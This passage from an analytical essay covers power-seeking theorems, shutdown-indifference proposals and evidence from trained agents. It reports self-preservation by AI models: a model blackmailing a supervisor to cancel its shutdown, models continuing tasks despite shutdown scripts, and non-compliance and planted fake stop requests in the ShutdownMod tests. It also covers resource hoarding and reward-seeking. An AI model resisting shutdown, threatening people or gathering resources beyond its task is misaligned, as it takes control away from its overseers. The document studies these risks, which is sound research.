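Thorstad objects that agents like these pass up longer lives they could use well. In the example grid, a neutral agent collects 3 on average when it could always collect 4. If the second coin were worth 400, the agent would still press the button only half the time, collecting 201 on average. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax, and it has no upper limit.

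Cullen and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that Usefulness differs from ordinary usefulness. But an agent that always collected the larger coin would have to prefer longer lives, and so might resist shutdown. They also expect their agent to choose the length of its life at random only when it can determine that length for certain. In most real work, its shutdown time would be uncertain, and it would follow a rule like Neutrality+ instead.

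That seems a reasonable answer for ordinary tasks, where people can decide how long the agent should run. But the drawback remains when a small effort by the agent would prevent an accidental shutdown that nobody wants.

### Agents that want to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson propose almost the opposite approach, which they call shutdown-seeking AI. Designers give the agent the ultimate goal of shutting down and make useful work the way to achieve it. In the theorems' terms, this restricts the set of goals. Like the Pac-Man designers who always rank death first, they rule out every swap that would put another outcome above shutdown.

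Such an agent wants resources only if they bring shutdown closer. Suppose people will switch it off once it has built 100 cars, which would take ten days with one machine. If it could spend one day buying a second machine and then finish in five more, it would buy the machine. But it would have no reason to stockpile resources for use after the job.

The limit depends on people keeping control of the switch. If the agent can switch itself off, it may do no work at all. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a similar agent from earlier work that shuts down immediately if it can. If people refuse to switch the agent off, it has a reason to gather whatever would force them to do it, including the means to do serious harm.

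### Agents that are unsure what people want

In the *off-switch game*, a robot doesn't know what a person wants but tries to help them get it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the person, and the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the action only when it is worth 10, so waiting is worth 5 on average. Thorstad makes a similar point against Thornley's theorem, arguing that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous.

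This changes the assumption that the agent's goal is fixed whatever people do, since their actions now give the agent information about its goal. It doesn't make resources less useful, and may make them more useful. Suppose a person wants one of M, R1 and R2, each with equal probability, and will tell the robot which one later. The robot can deliver the right outcome a third of the time from the modest region and two-thirds of the time from the rich region. An agent with a known goal prefers the rich region for most goals, but this robot prefers it outright. It could be held back by learning that people don't want it to have the resources.

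That safeguard depends on the robot interpreting people correctly. Carey gives an example in which there is a 10% chance that programmers made a sign error in the robot's reward function. In half of those cases, the robot expects an action to be worth 54 when it is actually worth −50, and no instruction from the person changes its decision. This 5% chance of losing 50 amounts to an average loss of 2.5, while the most the person can gain is 2. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot can choose to ignore it.

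### Adding a separate term for low impact

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines five separate utilities:

1. U₁, for waiting until a person approves an action
2. U₂, for keeping the off switch working
3. U₃, for telling the truth
4. U₄, for having a low impact
5. U₅, for doing the task

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + α₅U₅, where each weight α is smaller than the one before it. The gaps between the weights have to be large enough that no gain on the task can outweigh breaking a safety rule.

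The low-impact term looks like the natural restraint on acquiring resources. It uses a list of k auxiliary goals, each of which gives a state a score between 0 and 1, and penalises the average change in their expected scores:

U₄ = −(1/k) × Σ |expected score before the action − expected score after it|

Suppose there are ten auxiliary goals, and one measures how much computing power the agent controls. Buying computers that raise that score from 0 to 1 lowers U₄ by 0.1. If the task utility ranges from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1, Nayebi's condition requires α₄ to be more than 200 to rule out a penalty of this size. With α₄ = 201, the penalty lowers the agent's total utility by 20.1, while the task can add at most 20 in a single step. The theorems' retargetability condition then fails for this choice, because no rearrangement of the task rewards makes the agent buy the computers.

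But this works only if one of the auxiliary goals measures computing power. Nayebi suggests measures such as whether the off switch works and whether the power supply is intact, and the proofs don't require any particular choice. If none of the measures changes when the agent buys computers, U₄ doesn't restrain it. U₁ still makes the agent wait for approval, but a person might well approve a purchase that looks useful.

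Nayebi's model for longer tasks adds a score that tracks people's gradual loss of control. The agent may not take actions that are expected to raise the score more than doing nothing would. Designers decide how much each kind of action adds to the score, so this rule restrains purchases only if designers treat them as risky.

Longer tasks also weaken the low-impact penalty. The agent incurs it once, when it acquires the computers, but can benefit from them in every later round. If they add 5 to its task utility each round and γ is 0.9, they add 50 in total, far more than the penalty of 20.1.

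Nayebi's theorem for longer tasks avoids this problem by requiring the safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of α₁ to α₄ and the largest weighted task utility. One of these margins is always smaller than α₄, and the first four weights add up to more than 4α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which requires γ to be below 1/9. An agent that impatient has little reason to invest in anything, so the guarantee doesn't cover the patient agents to which the power-seeking theorems apply most clearly. Designers could instead apply the penalty in every round that the agent keeps the computers. A penalty of 20.1 a round would always exceed what the computers could add to the task.

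## Do the predictions carry over to trained systems?

The power-seeking theorems take an agent's goal as given, but developers of current AI systems don't write a goal down. They adjust a neural network until it behaves well on its training tasks, and many different goals could explain that behaviour. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what those goals imply when the agent faces a situation unlike its training.

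### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar call the set of such goals the *training-compatible goal set*. A reward function belongs to it if the trained agent's actions are optimal for that function in every state the agent visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit this training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

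They then place the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on, and assume that it cannot reach any of its training states from there. Changing the rewards of the states it can reach would not change what the agent did in training, so swapping two of those rewards gives another training-compatible goal, as condition 2 of Turner and Tadepalli's definition requires.

The swap exchanges the rewards of the shutdown state and a recurrent state, which the agent can keep revisiting. In the model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Let V be the discounted number of visits it can make to the recurrent state, so that carrying on is worth at least V times that state's reward. If V is more than 1 and shutdown is still optimal, shutdown must have the higher reward. After the swap, the agent can collect that higher reward more than once by carrying on, so shutting down is no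 longer optimal.

Theorem 2 is about the number of these swaps. If n reachable recurrent states have a V of more than 1, then in every orbit of training-compatible goals, at least n times as many goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutting down. Leaving out ties, the share that favours avoiding shutdown is at least n/(n + 1). This share can grow as the agent becomes more patient, because more recurrent states then meet the condition.

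Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent could settle forever in either of two states, X and Y, so V is 10 for both. If the reward is 30 for shutdown, 2 for X and 1 for Y, then shutting down is worth 30 and the best alternative, settling in X, is worth 2 × 10 = 20. There are six ways to assign these three rewards. Shutdown is best in the two that give it the 30, and carrying on is best in the other four, which is exactly the guaranteed two-thirds.

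With rewards of 3, 2 and 1, all six favour carrying on, because even a reward of 2 is worth 20 to an agent that can collect it forever. The result is this lopsided because the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. In Turner and colleagues' eight-state environment, an agent in *off* collects its reward at every step, and under that convention the split would be four to two again. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. An agent that lost 1 at every step until it shut down would shut down as soon as it could.

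### Built-in and learned indifference

Utility indifference rules out the swap only where the compensation applies. Suppose a system calculates the compensation term from the agent's own expectations in each new situation and adds it to whatever baseline goal training produced. The compensation then cancels the value of shutdown in new states as it did in old ones.

Suppose that designers only train the agent to act as if it were indifferent, perhaps by including the compensation in its training rewards. Some goals that fit this training would make the agent indifferent everywhere, but others would do so only in the situations it was trained in. Say the agent was trained in a warehouse and now works in a shipyard, where it faces the four-outcome choice between a modest region and a rich one, with a shutdown button it can block. If nothing in the warehouse determined how it values the four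 shipyard outcomes, all 24 rankings are possible again, and 18 of them favour blocking the button.

The same 24 rankings favour the rich region by 16 to 8, the same two-to-one majority as for an agent that is indifferent everywhere. If there is a 90% chance that the agent's indifference carries over to the shipyard, and a 10% chance that it has one of the 24 rankings at random, then it has a 7.5% chance of favouring blocking and a two-thirds chance of favouring the rich region. Raising the 90% to 100% would remove the risk of it favouring blocking, but the chance of it favouring the rich region would still be two-thirds.

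The problem is worse if blocking shutdown takes resources, because an agent whose learned indifference to shutdown fails in a new setting regains its second reason to acquire resources, which is to protect itself.

Krakovna and Kramar consider an extreme change of environment. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna consider small changes and get more reassuring results. Suppose that every policy within ε of the best possible score shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best that doesn't "play dead" shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average. Playing dead means going to a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that the agent can leave.

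This theorem doesn't help much with a shutdown-indifferent agent, though. Such an agent loses nothing by blocking the button, so some of its best policies block it and may never shut down. The theorem's starting condition then fails even in the original environment. Designers would have to give the agent some small reason to leave the button alone before they could test whether that reason still works in a new environment. Results from grid-world agents trained to be neutral about the length of their lives are more encouraging. These agents stayed fairly neutral in grids they hadn't seen, but those grids were much like the ones they were trained on.

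### What a count of goals says about one agent

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some goals are more likely than others in practice. Krakovna and Kramar accept that training shapes goals to reflect what people want, so they count only the goals that fit the training. But they assume that training is equally likely to produce any of these goals, which Thorstad finds implausible.

Thorstad asks what you would do if you found somebody's pet albino snake unattended. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. You have probably never been in this situation, but your chance of walking away isn't just one in four, because you learned long ago not to steal or hurt animals. Language models also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

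If infinitely many reward functions fit the training, "equally likely" has no obvious meaning. Thorstad suggests restricting the rewards to finitely many values, but the probabilities could then depend on the choice of values.

This objection seems right about language models. If each state is the whole text a model has read so far, almost every conversation puts it in a state it never visited in training. If training didn't constrain what a model does in such states, the model couldn't reliably answer a new arithmetic question or fix a bug in unfamiliar code.

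But learned behaviour carries over whether it is good or bad. An agent that has learned to respect shutdown requests in a hundred settings will probably respect them in the next one, and if it has also learned in a hundred coding tasks that it does better with more computing power, it will probably seek more in the next task. Rejecting Krakovna and Kramar's assumption therefore removes their argument that shutdown avoidance returns in new situations, but gives no reason to expect less resource acquisition. Thorstad also grants that current training may include too few shutdown requests, and that more of them would improve safety.

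A related objection applies to all the theorems based on orbits. Thorstad interprets a count of goals as a claim about luck, meaning that an agent with a goal that favours shutdown is lucky because it could easily have had one of the many rearranged goals that don't. But some of those rearranged goals were never a serious possibility.

The theorems can tolerate some departure from equal probabilities. In the four-outcome example, two of the six baseline goals favour the modest region and four favour the rich one. Suppose training makes each of the first two r times as likely as each of the other four. The chance that the agent favours the rich region is then 4/(4 + 2r):

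| r | Chance of favouring the rich region |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 17% |

More generally, when a choice is retargetable with multiplicity n, the larger set of options is at least as likely to be chosen as the smaller one if each goal that favours the smaller set is at most n times as likely as each of its partners. So a defender of the theorems can say that the more options resources bring, the more strongly training has to favour goals that select the smaller set to overturn the prediction.

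Thorstad anticipates this reply. Besides robbing the old lady, one could blackmail or murder her. Each added option produces many more rearranged goals that favour a crime, but it hardly changes the chance that a decent person commits one. In the table's terms, r rises with n, because whatever taught the person not to rob also taught them not to blackmail.

That works well for options that share a feature the agent has been trained to avoid, such as harm to people. It works less well for resources in general. A company that trains an agent to write software has no reason to teach it that using more computing power is wrong, and is quite likely to teach it the opposite. The objection therefore does more to weaken the prediction that agents will take resources from other people than the prediction that they will acquire resources at all. It doesn't affect Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems,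 which concern one goal at a time, but applying them still requires knowing which goal the agent has.

Thorstad's Dreamland is a harmless region with so many states that most goals favour it. It raises a different problem, how to decide what counts as an outcome. For a trained agent, the answer depends on which differences it has learned to care about. If R1 and R2 differ only in the colour of the delivery vans, and the agent is indifferent to colour, then the rich region offers only one outcome, just like the modest one, and most goals no longer favour it.

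The best reply is to count only the differences that matter to the agent. An agent trained on many kinds of work cares about many things, and money or computing power affects most of them. The prediction therefore still holds, but much of its support now comes from facts about the agent's training rather than the size of the state space.

### What training reinforces

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal. They cite Turner's 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, for the point that an agent may not learn to pursue the reward used in training. Reinforcement learning uses reward to change the network so that behaviour that earned high reward becomes more common, whatever the reason behind it. Designers who add a compensation term to the training reward therefore can't assume that the agent's goal will include one.

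Experiments have given mixed results on whether models come to pursue reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader favored. vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* but didn't find the effect. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* implies that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it is rare to begin with, so the answer may well differ between AI models.

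What an agent learns in training affects whether it stays indifferent to shutdown. A reward-seeking agent whose training reward included compensation for shutdown would expect that compensation wherever it expected the same grading, which comes close to built-in indifference. An agent that had only learned to leave one particular button alone might not recognise a different button.

Researchers can also directly study how training changes behaviour, without counting goals. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This is a different question from retargetability, which concerns whether an agent would choose differently if its goal were rearranged. A procedure can be retargetable even if training never produces the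 rearranged goal. But such measurements could replace the assumption that all goals in an orbit are equally likely.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent asks for extra computing time in 20% of its attempts at a task. It succeeds in 80% of those attempts and 60% of the others. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, with no separate reward for asking, the share of attempts in which it asks rises from 20% to 25% after one round and 31% after two.

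The agent may also disable its shutdown button in some attempts. If the training reward includes the right compensation, doing so earns no extra reward, so training doesn't directly favour it. Training on a compensated reward therefore has much the same effect as utility indifference in an agent's goals. It removes the advantage of resisting shutdown but leaves the advantage of acquiring resources.

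However, training can make a behavior more common without rewarding it, if the behavior tends to accompany one that is rewarded. Suppose the agent disables the button in half of the attempts in which it asks for extra computing time but in only a tenth of the others, which comes to 18% of all attempts. As requests for computing time become more common, this share rises to 20% after one round and 22% after two, although disabling the button is never rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small simulated policy. The reward depended only on the quality of each action, but a second trait spread when it accompanied high quality and declined when it accompanied poor quality.

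The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method, which a language model's developers used to make predictions before reinforcement learning began. They combined how common a behaviour already was with how much the reward favoured it. After they fitted a single constant to one run, their predictions of how much each component of the reward would rise had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. They also used such predictions to suppress unwanted habits, such as overly templated answers. Resource acquisition might be harder to predict this way, because an agent may rarely have the chance to acquire anything important during training.

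### Language models that are told to stop

Most of the direct evidence from language models concerns shutdown. Thorstad recounts a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Like the chess robot's padlock, this information was a resource only because it could help prevent shutdown, so a shutdown-indifferent agent would have had no use for it.

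Thorstad also describes a larger study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

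Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the task, but only 2% of the time when told that it took priority over any other instruction. Thorstad notes that this was one study of one harmless task, and that most of the resistance came from a single model.

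DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting anything other than an immediate shutdown as a failure. The model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the team warned it in advance and instructed it to comply, compliance rose to 84%. When the instruction made clear that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time, even when the team told it that it would be wiped and replaced. It also complied every time, even without the clearer instructions, if the shutdown came only after it had finished its task.

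These results suggest that the model avoided shutdown to finish its work rather than to survive. This is consistent with the theory behind the theorems, since Omohundro's chess robot would also resist shutdown without fearing death. The results also show that a reason to avoid shutdown can be weak enough for one clear sentence to override it, which counting goals could not have revealed.

The largest of these experiments is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which cuts off a record of an agent at work, inserts a request to stop and tests what a model does next. It covers seven models and 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six different requests at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its trusted operator.

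Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of software tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The signature check turned out to matter a great deal. The team also ran tests without it, and planted unauthorised stop requests in files that the model would read during its work. On the command-line tasks, the results were:

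| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

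Gemini rarely ignored a real request to stop, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones. Fable 5 did the reverse when it had no way to tell real requests from fake ones. Designers of a shutdown-indifferent agent also have to separate real requests from fake ones when they define what counts as a press of the shutdown button.

Doubt about who sent the request doesn't explain every failure. In the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. Kimi confirmed one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a completed fix. When a request to stop mentioned that the token budget was nearly used up, Kimi took this as a reason to hurry. (A stated reason may not be the real one, and in about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench the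 model gave none.)

An agent that followed Soares and colleagues' formula wouldn't behave like this. After the shutdown button is pressed, it pursues only the shutdown utility, so a nearly finished task wouldn't affect its choice unless the shutdown utility included it. But a model that always stops in *ShutdownMod* isn't necessarily indifferent to shutdown. Indifference is about whether an agent would try to prevent the request, and *ShutdownMod* tests only what a model does once the request has arrived. The same model might have prevented the request if it had had the chance.

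### Measuring resource acquisition

A model could stop every time somebody asked and still gather as many resources as possible in the meantime. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* treats not resisting shutdown as the test of not seeking power, so its measure would miss this. The paper represents shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave, and for an agent with a known reward function it measures how many steps the agent takes to get there. A robot that sweeps the floor for ten steps and then shuts down gets the same score as one that spends the ten steps buying every computer in town and then shuts down.

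Gunter and colleagues justify this measure by arguing that a power-seeking system will nearly always avoid shutdown, since it has no power if it can't act. A system that seeks power in other ways but accepts shutdown could do some damage, though probably not much, because people would shut it down as soon as they noticed.

For a shutdown-indifferent agent, the first of these arguments fails because the agent's goal gives it reasons to acquire resources but none to avoid being shut down. The second holds only if people notice in time and can undo what the agent has done. That isn't guaranteed if it has built machines without a stop command or taken over an electricity supply that people depend on. Gunter and colleagues allow extra conditions on what counts as safe, such as having created no remote subagents, but they expect these to be hard to measure. Another condition could limit the resources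 the agent holds when it shuts down. The robot with the computers would fail this condition unless it had already passed them on.

Much simpler agents provide some evidence of acquisition without any shutdown. Thorstad cites one that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys. It came to value keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible where there were many, and then destroyed the forest in a new environment.

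Neither case fits the argument that resources are useful because they add options. Once an agent has enough keys for every chest, another key adds no options. These agents collected too much because collecting had accompanied success during training, which is closer to learning a correlation than to instrumental reasoning. A trained agent might therefore gather more of some resource than the theorems would predict from the goal its developers intended.

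Thorstad doubts that capable language models would make this mistake, and reports that GPT-4o, when asked, explained why hoarding keys would be pointless. This shows that the model understands the game, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do over a long task in which acquiring more resources had nearly always helped before.

A better test would vary separately whether a resource helps with the task and whether it helps the agent avoid shutdown. Experimenters could, for example, offer a model extra computing power at a small cost in four versions of the same job. If the resource doesn't affect the chance of a press in any other way, and its benefits outweigh its cost, the predictions are:

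| What the extra computing power does | Ordinary agent | Shutdown-indifferent agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps with the task and with avoiding shutdown | Takes it | Takes it |
| Helps only with the task | Takes it | Takes it |
| Helps only with avoiding shutdown | Takes it | Leaves it |
| Helps with neither | Leaves it | Leaves it |

The third version would show whether training had made the model indifferent to shutdown, and the second would show whether it still acquired resources. A model that took the computing power even in the fourth version would resemble the key collector, and making it indifferent to shutdown would not stop it from taking the computing power.
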